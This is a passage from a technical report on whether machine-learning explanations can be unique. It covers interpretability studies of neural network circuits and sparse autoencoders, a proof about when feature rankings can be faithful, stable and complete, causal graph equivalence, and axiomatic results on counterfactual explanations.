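Similar choices arise inside neural networks. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the steps a network takes to compute its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so.

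The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. An explanation has to state which algorithm the network uses and where each step takes place. Researchers can look for either the algorithm or the locations first.

One strategy is to find where the network does the computation before interpreting it. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains a path from the inputs to the output. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and called it perfect if it computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each perfect circuit by dividing every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s and finding a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's response to its inputs.

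The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. The test is *causal alignment*. Suppose a neuron is meant to hold the value of "A and B".

1. Run the network on the inputs (1, 1), where "A and B" is 1, and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on (1, 0), but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
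3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. Setting "A and B" to 1 changes its output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 0.

The share of such swaps on which network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Alignment is perfect when they always agree.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 interpretations in total. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on this network, and both aligned perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

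As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

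Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network.

Such counts overstate the disagreement, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Twelve connections that we could keep or drop in any combination would produce 4,096 circuits, more than the digit network's 3,209.

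Some of the algorithms are also the same computation in different words. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that align perfectly, in a total of 12 ways. One formula is "A or B, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two differ only in which values they label 0 and which 1, and their alignments use the same neurons. The other two form a similar pair, with a redundant check that at least one input is 1. Merging each pair leaves two formulas and six alignments.

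Interpretations of a single circuit can differ depending on where a researcher divides the activations. In the same network, one neuron counts as "not both" if the dividing line is at −0.003 and as "neither" if it is at 0.321. Both labels are correct but incomplete, because the neuron evidently distinguishes three cases (no 1s, one 1 and two 1s) and a gate with only two values has to merge two of them.

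### A fixed model with several explanations

The explanations of the retrained credit models differed because the models themselves differed. Here the network and all its weights are fixed, but several explanations pass the same tests. Two researchers can therefore study the same network correctly and publish different explanations.

When a network has many valid explanations, someone who wants just one can take any of them without a trade-off. A trade-off appears when they also want that explanation to cover every way the network could produce the behaviour, or want the choice not to be arbitrary.

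### Features that depend on the random seed

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, so researchers often use *sparse autoencoders* to break its activations into readable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

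Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that rebuild the activation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. For the language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder, 42 percent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000, 30 percent were. Across nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

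Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations that predicted well when they would be active, so a researcher with only one autoencoder would miss readable features that another would have found. The amount of overlap also depends on the method. An older design gave more overlap, and earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 found that more than 90 percent of features recurred. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

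Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. One difficulty is that the activations may not contain enough information to determine the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

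A sparse autoencoder is itself a model fitted to data, so this resembles the Rashomon effect, except that the many good models are now used to explain another model. The OR rule is a cleaner example of several explanations for one model, because its two reasons follow from the rule without any training.

### Alternative groups of neurons in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something close to the OR rule in three small language models. He gave them two-step questions, including one whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. To answer it, a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often made the model prefer the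 intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the correct one. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see which were enough to flip the answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | Flipped questions with non-overlapping alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
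| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts the questions for which two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each flip the answer. There were two such groups for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but for only 4 of the other 13. This difference is plausible because a smaller change is enough to reverse a weak preference. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small preference after seeing some of the results.

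He identified these alternatives from the scores the models gave to the two answers, without checking what text the models would produce. Copying activations from an unrelated question also caused much of the drop in the correct answer's score, so the neurons don't simply carry the information "Simba". The experiment is still good evidence that different groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer.

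Other work from 2026 reaches similar conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits growing so fast with network size that some must produce nearly equal outputs. If the model's preferred answer has a clear lead, the small differences between those outputs don't change it. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that each is a recognisable mechanism.

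### Alignment with a network that can't do the task

Causal alignment allows even more explanations if we can redescribe the network's activations freely. In a large model, a single neuron rarely represents a single variable, so researchers apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They then swap the values of these coordinates between inputs and convert the result back. Most researchers use only rotations or other linear maps.

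In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves the task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer.

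Roughly, the first condition allows the map to recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. The second allows it to convert any swapped combination back into an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm whatever computation the network performs.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues reached perfect alignment between an algorithm for this task and language models with random, untrained weights. A flexible enough map can therefore make an untrained network appear to implement an algorithm.

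The maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from their training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. Testing with new names would therefore reveal this particular false explanation. In another task, the maps failed to align one algorithm that the theorem covers, probably because they weren't flexible enough. In practice, then, researchers can find only some of the explanations that the theorem allows.

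Linear maps did much worse on untrained networks, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own during training. That seems a good reason to prefer them, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify this preference. If a network stores some information nonlinearly, a linear map could miss it.

### Better tests

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't rule out every false explanation either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an alignment map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. Under this rule, which no competent language model follows, "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are".

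The trick needs two directions in activation space. One separates masculine from feminine subjects, and moving along the other changes the verb from singular to plural. The model doesn't connect the two, but the map can combine them into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between sentences then changes the verb by shifting the activations along the second direction, depending on the subjects' gender as measured along the first. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the two groups of subjects are separated clearly enough relative to the size of the shift required, and that even a rotation can under stricter conditions.

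A more plausible candidate was the carried 1 in addition. In 27 + 64 the units carry a 1, while in 18 + 11 they don't, so copying the "carry" value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map for Llama 3.1 8B that produced such changes. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 on average. The model evidently needs those dimensions very little to add, though the test is not conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

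In a different check from Yavuz's study, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model's preference depended on these neurons, but they apparently held no information specific to the question.

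These checks can reject explanations that would pass a test based only on swaps, but they don't guarantee that just one will remain. Both reasons in the OR rule are true, so even a better test couldn't eliminate either.

### Different explanations that don't conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or locations. Many differences between explanations don't meet this definition. For example, one person might describe a program as sorting a list while another describes the electrical signals in the processor, and both can be right.

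The level of description matters in language models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits of large components with circuits of individual neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but much the same components also appeared in circuits for different tasks. The neurons were specific to the task but varied between examples. Two circuits can also differ because they explain different cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of what people consider one task.

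Some disagreements disappear with a change of coordinates. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a sparse autoencoder trained on one small language model failed badly on a separately trained copy, but after a single rotation of the activations it worked almost as well as on the original. He also reports that the two models' feature directions matched closely before the rotation, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the rotation was essentially random. A difference in coordinates can't explain the results of Paulo and Belrose, whose autoencoders all used the same model and therefore the same coordinates.

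Even the incompatible explanations of the XOR networks may not contradict each other. In the network with four formulas, two alignments place "A or B" in different neurons of the same layer. Each correctly predicts the effect of swapping its neuron's activation. They contradict each other only if we also assume that "A or B" has just one location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

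### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One view is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, provided it lets us predict and control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network agree about every input and every intervention, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

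Passing the same tests does not guarantee that much agreement. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be detecting doctors or men, and both explanations fit the data perfectly. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would show which explanation is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations to remain accurate on inputs unlike the training data.

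Prediction and control can also require different explanations. From "late payments were enough", the applicant can correctly predict that the lender will refuse her for as long as she pays late, whatever happens to her debt. But she can't learn from it how to get approved, because for that she has to remove both sufficient reasons. A researcher who wants to stop a language model from behaving in some way has the same problem. She might disable a circuit that is enough to produce the behaviour, only for another part of the network to take over, as earlier studies cited by Yavuz found. She needs a list of all the mechanisms that could produce the behaviour, or at least a test that shows none is left.

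## What a proof of necessity would have to show

The researcher looking for every mechanism behind a behaviour has only one network to explain, but she can't have an explanation that is both short and exhaustive. In the case with two correlated features, the conflict came instead from a second model. The seven cases differ in how many models there are to explain and in which properties conflict.

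| Case | Models to explain | Properties that conflict | What removes the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated features | Many | A ranking that is faithful, stable and complete | Explaining one model, or effects so different that no good model reverses the order |
| Recidivism: race and sex against age, priors and felony charge | Many | None | No conflict to remove |
| Retrained credit models | Many | A reason that is true of the lender's model and the same under every good model | Explaining only the lender's model |
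| A small model as accurate as a complex one | Many | None between accuracy and simplicity | The good models include a simple one |
| Classifier on a line | One | Advice that works for everyone and varies continuously | A smaller budget or a convex approved region |
| Coin-toss table | One | A description that is short and accurate | A function with a short rule |
| OR rule and XOR network | One | An explanation that is short and covers every reason | A decision with only one sufficient reason |

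Whether many good models produce a conflict depends on what people want from the explanation. Accuracy and simplicity don't conflict in the FICO models, but no ranking of the models' features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

### Three different claims

"The Rashomon effect is necessary for explanation trade-offs" can mean at least three things:

- *The ranking claim:* faithfulness, stability and completeness conflict only if there is a reversal among the models.
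- *The general claim:* every explanation trade-off requires the Rashomon effect.
- *The single-model claim:* a fully specified system has no explanation trade-offs.

The general claim implies the single-model claim, because a system with one model can't have the Rashomon effect. A single model with a trade-off therefore refutes both. The ranking claim is much narrower and is true under the usual definition of faithfulness.

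### A proof of the ranking claim

Caraker and colleagues prove that reversals cause the conflict. The following proof of the converse is original to this report. It holds for any set of models and any finite number of features, and it uses their main definition of faithfulness, which is that the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever a model gives $j$ a larger attribution than $k$. Suppose the models contain no reversal.

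1. Draw an arrow from $j$ to $k$ if at least one model gives $j$ the larger attribution. Since there are no reversals, no model gives $k$ the larger one, so $\varphi_j(g) \ge \varphi_k(g)$ for every model $g$.
2. Suppose the arrows form a cycle from $j_1$ to $j_2$ and so on through $j_n$ back to $j_1$. Let $f$ be a model that gives $j_1$ a larger attribution than $j_2$. Then
$$\varphi_{j_1}(f) > \varphi_{j_2}(f) \ge \dots \ge \varphi_{j_n}(f) \ge \varphi_{j_1}(f),$$
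which would make a number larger than itself. There are therefore no cycles.
3. Without cycles, at least one feature has no arrow pointing to it. Put that feature first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. If several features qualify, take the first in alphabetical order.
4. The result ranks every pair and is the same for every model, so it is complete and stable. It is also faithful, because whenever a model gives $j$ more than $k$, there is an arrow from $j$ to $k$, and $k$ can't enter the ranking until $j$ has.

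Together with the published theorem, this shows that a faithful, stable and complete ranking exists if and only if no two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. One reversed pair is therefore enough to cause the conflict, whereas that theorem assumes a reversal for every pair in a correlated group.

For a finite set of models, an easier way to find the ranking is to average each feature's attributions across the models. Suppose one model gives debt, late payments and renting attributions of 3, 3 and 1, and another gives them 4, 2 and 2. Neither model reverses the other, and the averages of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 put the features in an order that is faithful to both. Averaging always works when no models reverse each other, because a feature that is ahead in some models and behind in none must have the higher average. If some models do reverse each other, averaging can hide the disagreement.

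A reversal requires two models that work differently, so the Rashomon effect is necessary for the ranking conflict if the models being compared are the members of a Rashomon set. It isn't sufficient, because the debt rule and the rule that combines debt with renting work differently but allow a common ranking.

### Ties can change the answer

Caraker and colleagues checked their theorem in Lean for two definitions of faithfulness. The proof above uses the one-way definition, under which a ranking may put either feature first if a model gives them equal attributions. Under the two-way definition, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ if and only if the model gives $j$ the larger attribution. Equal attributions then require a tie in the ranking, which completeness forbids.

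The debt rule gives no attribution to late payments or renting, so the two features tie, and under the two-way definition even this single rule has no ranking that is both faithful and complete. Reversals still cause the conflict, but they are no longer necessary for it. The conflict now occurs exactly when two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders or some model ties a pair.

The original theorem holds under either definition, so the difference does not matter for proving that the conflict exists. For the converse, whether the ranking claim is true depends on which definition is used.

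### Trade-offs with a single model

The classifier on a line refutes both the single-model claim and the general claim, because with a budget of 1 no attribution for it can both vary continuously and give everyone advice that works. Fokkema and colleagues' argument would be unchanged if the lender had written this rule by hand, with no training data, no loss and no other model in the class, because the argument does not involve a second model.

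The other single-model cases support the same conclusion but are easier to dispute. The coin-toss table creates a conflict only once we say how short and how accurate a description must be. The OR rule creates a conflict only for people who want a single reason that either covers the alternatives too or isn't chosen arbitrarily.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, provide further counterexamples. They consider methods that have to work for every classifier with finitely many possible inputs, and prove that no method can meet any of seven sets of requirements. One set contains these four:

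- Every decision has at least one explanation.
- No explanation is empty.
- An explanation contains only feature values that the person has.
- People with the same decision get the same explanations.

The lender that refuses anyone with late payments or high debt shows why these conflict. One refused applicant has late payments and low debt, while another pays on time and has high debt. They have no feature value in common, so only an empty explanation can be part of both records. The debt rule doesn't have this problem, because everyone it refuses has high debt and everyone it approves has low debt. Both lenders have one model, so the number of models can't explain why only one of them faces the conflict.

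The general claim could be saved by counting something other than models, but it would then mean little more than that demands conflict when no answer meets them all. It would also no longer have anything to do with equally accurate models. The term "Rashomon effect" would have to cover any case in which one answer has to serve several things that call for different answers. All three examples fit that description. People on opposite sides of the line need opposite advice, the two refused applicants need different reasons, and a million entries in the coin-toss table have to share one short description.

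### Three proposed escapes

Caraker and colleagues list three ways to escape their theorem, which they say are the only ones: zero correlation between the features, a deterministic model class that produces a single model, and an algorithm built to favor certain features. The ranking conflict exists exactly when there is a reversal, so we can test each escape by checking whether it removes every reversal.

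Zero correlation between features doesn't rule out a reversal. In the linear example, when two uncorrelated features have equal effects, two models within any positive tolerance can rank them in opposite orders. If both true coefficients are 1, one model can use 1.05 and 0.95 and another 0.95 and 1.05, and each raises the loss by only 0.005.

Another theorem in the same preprint leads to the same conclusion. When two features have equal effects and the loss is smooth with a well-defined minimum, the Rashomon set contains reversals at any positive tolerance, whether or not the features are correlated. In the linear regression version, correlation only affects how far the set extends in the direction that favours one feature over the other. That distance is shorter at zero correlation but still positive.

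The mistake may come from the definition of the Rashomon property, which covers only pairs of features within a correlated group. Uncorrelated features are in different groups, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't prove that they have no conflict.

A single deterministic model removes the ranking conflict under the one-way definition. But a deterministic training procedure can return the same model every time, as XGBoost did without random sampling, even though the Rashomon set still contains many other models.

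*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) separates the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural. The statistical causes are finite samples and noise, and the structural causes include unobserved variables. Fixing the random seed removes none of these, so a researcher who wants to know which feature matters more still has to consider the models that training didn't return.

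A built-in preference removes the conflict only if it is absolute. If a training program favours thermometer A and ranks it first in 90 percent of runs, the other 10 percent still produce reversals. The conflict disappears if the model class excludes every model that gives thermometer B more weight. Ranking A first is then faithful to all the remaining models, stable and complete, but it reflects only a preference that somebody built into the class, because the two thermometers are still equally informative.

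The list also leaves out some ways to escape the trade-off. With coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, reversing the order of the two features raises the loss by at least 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.005, there are infinitely many good models but none reverses the order, even though the features are correlated and nothing in the model class favours either of them. The theorem behind the list is supposed to cover any data with positive correlation, but its proof assumes that the two orders are equally likely, which requires the features to play symmetrical roles. In one of the preprint's simulations, features with a correlation of 0.5 and an effect gap of 0.2 never switched order.

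### Why necessity is harder to prove

To prove that reversals cause a conflict, Caraker and colleagues needed only two models and one pair of features that no ranking can handle. A proof of necessity usually needs a construction that works for every system *without* the supposed cause, like the procedure for sorting features by arrows.

The proof also has to state which demands it covers. If any demand counts, the general claim fails, because someone could ask for an explanation that names exactly one feature and also names two. Excluding demands that contradict each other in every case isn't enough. Working advice and continuity are compatible for a linear scoring formula with a cutoff, but not for the classifier on the line. A general theorem would have to exclude that pair or restrict the models, and give a reason besides the fact that the theorem would otherwise be false.

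One argument seems to avoid the problem. An explanation is *acceptable* for a model if it meets every demand other than stability. Under the assumption that every model has at least one acceptable explanation, a conflict requires at least two models, because if there is only one, its acceptable explanation is also stable and so meets all the demands.

This argument is valid for any list of demands, but its assumption restates the single-model claim. For the classifier on the line, no attribution is acceptable, so the argument doesn't apply. A useful theorem needs a condition that we can check without already knowing whether a suitable explanation exists. The absence of reversals is such a condition, because we can check it by comparing attributions, without constructing a ranking.

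It is also tempting to assume that if no two models conflict, there is no conflict at all. That is true of rankings but not of explanations in general. Suppose an applicant has late payments, high debt and a rented home, and three equally accurate rules all refuse her:

| Rule | Refuses anyone with | Features that were enough to refuse her |
|---|---|---|
| A | Late payments or high debt | Late payments, high debt |
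| B | Late payments or a rented home | Late payments, rented home |
| C | High debt or a rented home | High debt, rented home |

She wants one feature that was enough for a refusal under every rule. For any two of the rules, some feature was enough under both, but no feature was enough under all three, so comparing the models two at a time would miss the conflict. With rankings, the step that rules out cycles guarantees that agreement about each pair produces a single order. A proof for another kind of explanation would need its own version of that step.

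### Ruling out empty answers

If the demands are too weak, a worthless explanation can meet them all. Caraker and colleagues point out that giving every feature the same attribution, whatever the model, is perfectly stable and treats interchangeable features equally. This constant attribution satisfies any list of demands that doesn't require faithfulness, whether or not there are many good models, so a necessity theorem for such a list would be true but pointless.

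The three properties alone don't guarantee that a relation is a ranking. A relation that puts every feature above every other, in both directions, is complete, stable and faithful in the one-way sense. Caraker and colleagues exclude it in their Lean proof by requiring that no two features are each above the other.

A rule against empty answers can also be too strong. The requirement that every applicant get a non-empty explanation is one of the four that conflicted for the two refused applicants. A general theorem needs a rule that excludes worthless explanations without creating new conflicts.

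### Checking a condition on models nobody can list

A clearly stated condition can still be hard to check when there are too many models to list. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the related problem of determining whether causal models that fit the same observations also agree about what would happen if we intervened.

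The method finds an intervention for which the remaining candidate models predict different results, carries it out on the real system, and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within a cost limit would distinguish the remaining models. Anyone can check this from the remaining models alone, without knowing which model is true. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining model then makes the same predictions as the true one for all permitted interventions within the limit.

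The researchers tried this on networks that classify images of coloured digits, in which a digit's ink colour correlated with its size. Ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images, but after a single digit was edited, their answers differed from the shape-based labels 26 percent of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine whether a network relied on shape or colour.

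The guarantee fails if the true model isn't a candidate. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates covering interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 percent of the wrong certificates. A search for reversals has a similar weakness if it misses some good models.

### An exact condition for causal graphs

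Causal discovery has a result of the form that a general theorem would need. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no cycles. The graph implies that certain variables are independent, either outright or once we know the values of some others. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. Without further assumptions, we can't use observational data to distinguish such graphs, however much we collect.

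Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows from two others that have no link between them. A link between $X$ and $Y$ and another between $Y$ and $Z$ can form four graphs, depending on which way each arrow points.

| Graph | $X$ and $Z$ when $Y$ is unknown | $X$ and $Z$ when $Y$ is known |
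|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y \to Z$ | Dependent | Independent |
| $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ | Dependent | Independent |
| $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ | Dependent | Independent |
| $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$ | Independent | Dependent |

The graph with the collider is equivalent only to itself. The other three are equivalent to one another, so observational data can show that one of them is right but not which one.

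Caraker and colleagues present causal discovery as another instance of their impossibility result, but they count only two equivalent graphs for a three-variable chain. They seem to have left out the graph in which $Y$ causes both other variables. By their formula, choosing one of $n$ equivalent graphs is wrong in a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of cases, so the correct count of three raises the chain's fraction from one half to two thirds.

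That formula also assumes that all the equivalent graphs are equally likely to look best on a random dataset, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. But swapping $X$ and $Z$ turns one chain into the other and leaves the common-cause graph unchanged, so symmetry gives no reason to expect the common-cause graph to look best as often as each chain does.

The impossibility still holds after these corrections. Suppose we want to give every link a direction, use the same directions for every equivalent graph, and agree with each of those graphs. These requirements conflict if and only if the graph has an equivalent other than itself. Any two equivalent graphs differ in the direction of at least one link, so no single set of directions can agree with both. If the graph is equivalent only to itself, we can report its own directions.

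This result meets the requirements for a necessity proof because it states the demands, supplies an explanation whenever the condition is absent, and rules out empty answers by requiring a direction for every link. We can check whether two graphs are equivalent by comparing their links and colliders. The result is exact only if we know the independences and they all come from the graph. With a finite sample, we may infer the wrong ones.

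An experiment that sets $Y$ can resolve the conflict. Only $Z$ changes in the chain from $X$ to $Z$, only $X$ changes in the reverse chain, and both change if $Y$ is their common cause.

Some questions have a definite answer even without an experiment. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question *identified* if its answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. None of the three equivalent graphs has a direct link between $X$ and $Z$, so the question of whether such a link exists is identified. Whether $X$ causes $Y$ is not identified, because $X$ causes $Y$ in some of the graphs but not in others. McCormick argues that large language models make such differences easy to overlook by turning many compatible mechanisms into a single fluent story.

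### Complete lists of compatible demands

The result on causal graphs keeps the demands fixed and identifies the graphs for which they conflict. We can also vary the demands and find out which combinations a single method can satisfy on every classifier.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, work out which requirements can be met together by methods that explain a classifier using only a sample of its decisions. An explanation is a part of the record of the person whose decision is being explained, such as "no late payments". They define ten requirements and treat two as mandatory. An explanation must describe the person, and it must not fit anyone in the sample who received a different decision. Among combinations that include these two, they find exactly five minimal sets of requirements that no method can satisfy and five maximal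 sets that some method can satisfy.

One of the conflicts arises when every decision must have an explanation, no explanation may contain a part that the sample shows to be unnecessary, and explanations for opposite decisions must never fit the same person. Four made-up applicants illustrate it:

| Applicant | Late payments | High debt | Owns home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | Approved |
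| 2 | yes | no | no | Refused |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | Refused |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | Approved |

The only explanation for applicant 1's approval that has no unnecessary parts is "no late payments". Her other two feature values are not enough to explain it, because applicant 2 shares both and was refused. The only such explanation for applicant 3's refusal is "high debt", because applicant 4 shares his other two values and was approved. But a new applicant with high debt and no late payments would fit both the explanation for approval and the one for refusal.

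Only one classifier is involved here, but the conflict resembles the Rashomon effect because many different classifiers would make the same four decisions. The conflict disappears if we judge which parts are unnecessary by the classifier's decisions on all possible applicants. Amgoud and colleagues prove that all the requirements can then hold together.

Another conflict remains even with full knowledge of the classifier. A method can't report every valid explanation and also leave out those with unnecessary parts, though few people would want it to do both. Under the debt rule, "high debt" is a valid explanation for a refusal, and so is "high debt and a rented home", because adding an unnecessary detail doesn't make the explanation false.

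Amgoud and colleagues note that a method that never gives any explanations satisfies one of the five possible combinations.

Amgoud and Cooper's later paper is similarly thorough about counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision could have been different. It defines nine requirements and proves that each combination of them can be satisfied by some method, unless the seven impossible sets or logical implications between requirements exclude it. For some combinations, it also identifies all the methods that satisfy them. For example, if explanations must be non-empty and contain only feature values shared by everyone with the same decision, they have to be what the paper calls *global necessary reasons*. If a classifier recommends the beach on every hot day and no other day, "it is hot" is such a reason for that recommendation. Changing the temperature to mild or freezing always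 changes the recommendation.

These results show that a complete account is possible for a limited list of requirements. They don't depend on how many equally accurate models exist, since each concerns methods that explain one classifier at a time. Adding a requirement could create new conflicts, so neither list settles the general claim for every property someone might want from an explanation.

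### The search for a general theorem

No published theorem seems to show that the Rashomon effect is necessary for explanation trade-offs in general, although the search was limited. Because of the single-model counterexamples, any such theorem would have to restrict the models or the demands on explanations that it covers.

The closest candidate for a proof of necessity is later work by Caraker and colleagues, described in their code documentation. It extends their framework from feature rankings to other explanations, including the parts of a neural network that matter for a task. It also adds a stronger impossibility result for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. If two models give opposite answers, no answer can be both faithful and stable. This holds even without requiring completeness, because a yes-or-no question doesn't allow a tie.

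For yes-or-no questions, the converse is immediate: if all the models give the same answer, that answer is faithful and stable. But like the ranking claim, this covers only demands for agreement between models. It does not establish whether advice works or a description is short.

Caraker and colleagues also report an experiment relevant to necessity. Importance rankings of internal components had an average rank correlation of only 0.54 across ten separately trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-2, the correlation was 0.993. They interpret this as evidence that the instability vanishes without the Rashomon effect. The result fits the ranking claim, since models that barely differ should produce few reversals. But the experiment measured only the stability of rankings, so it can't show that other trade-offs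 also disappear.
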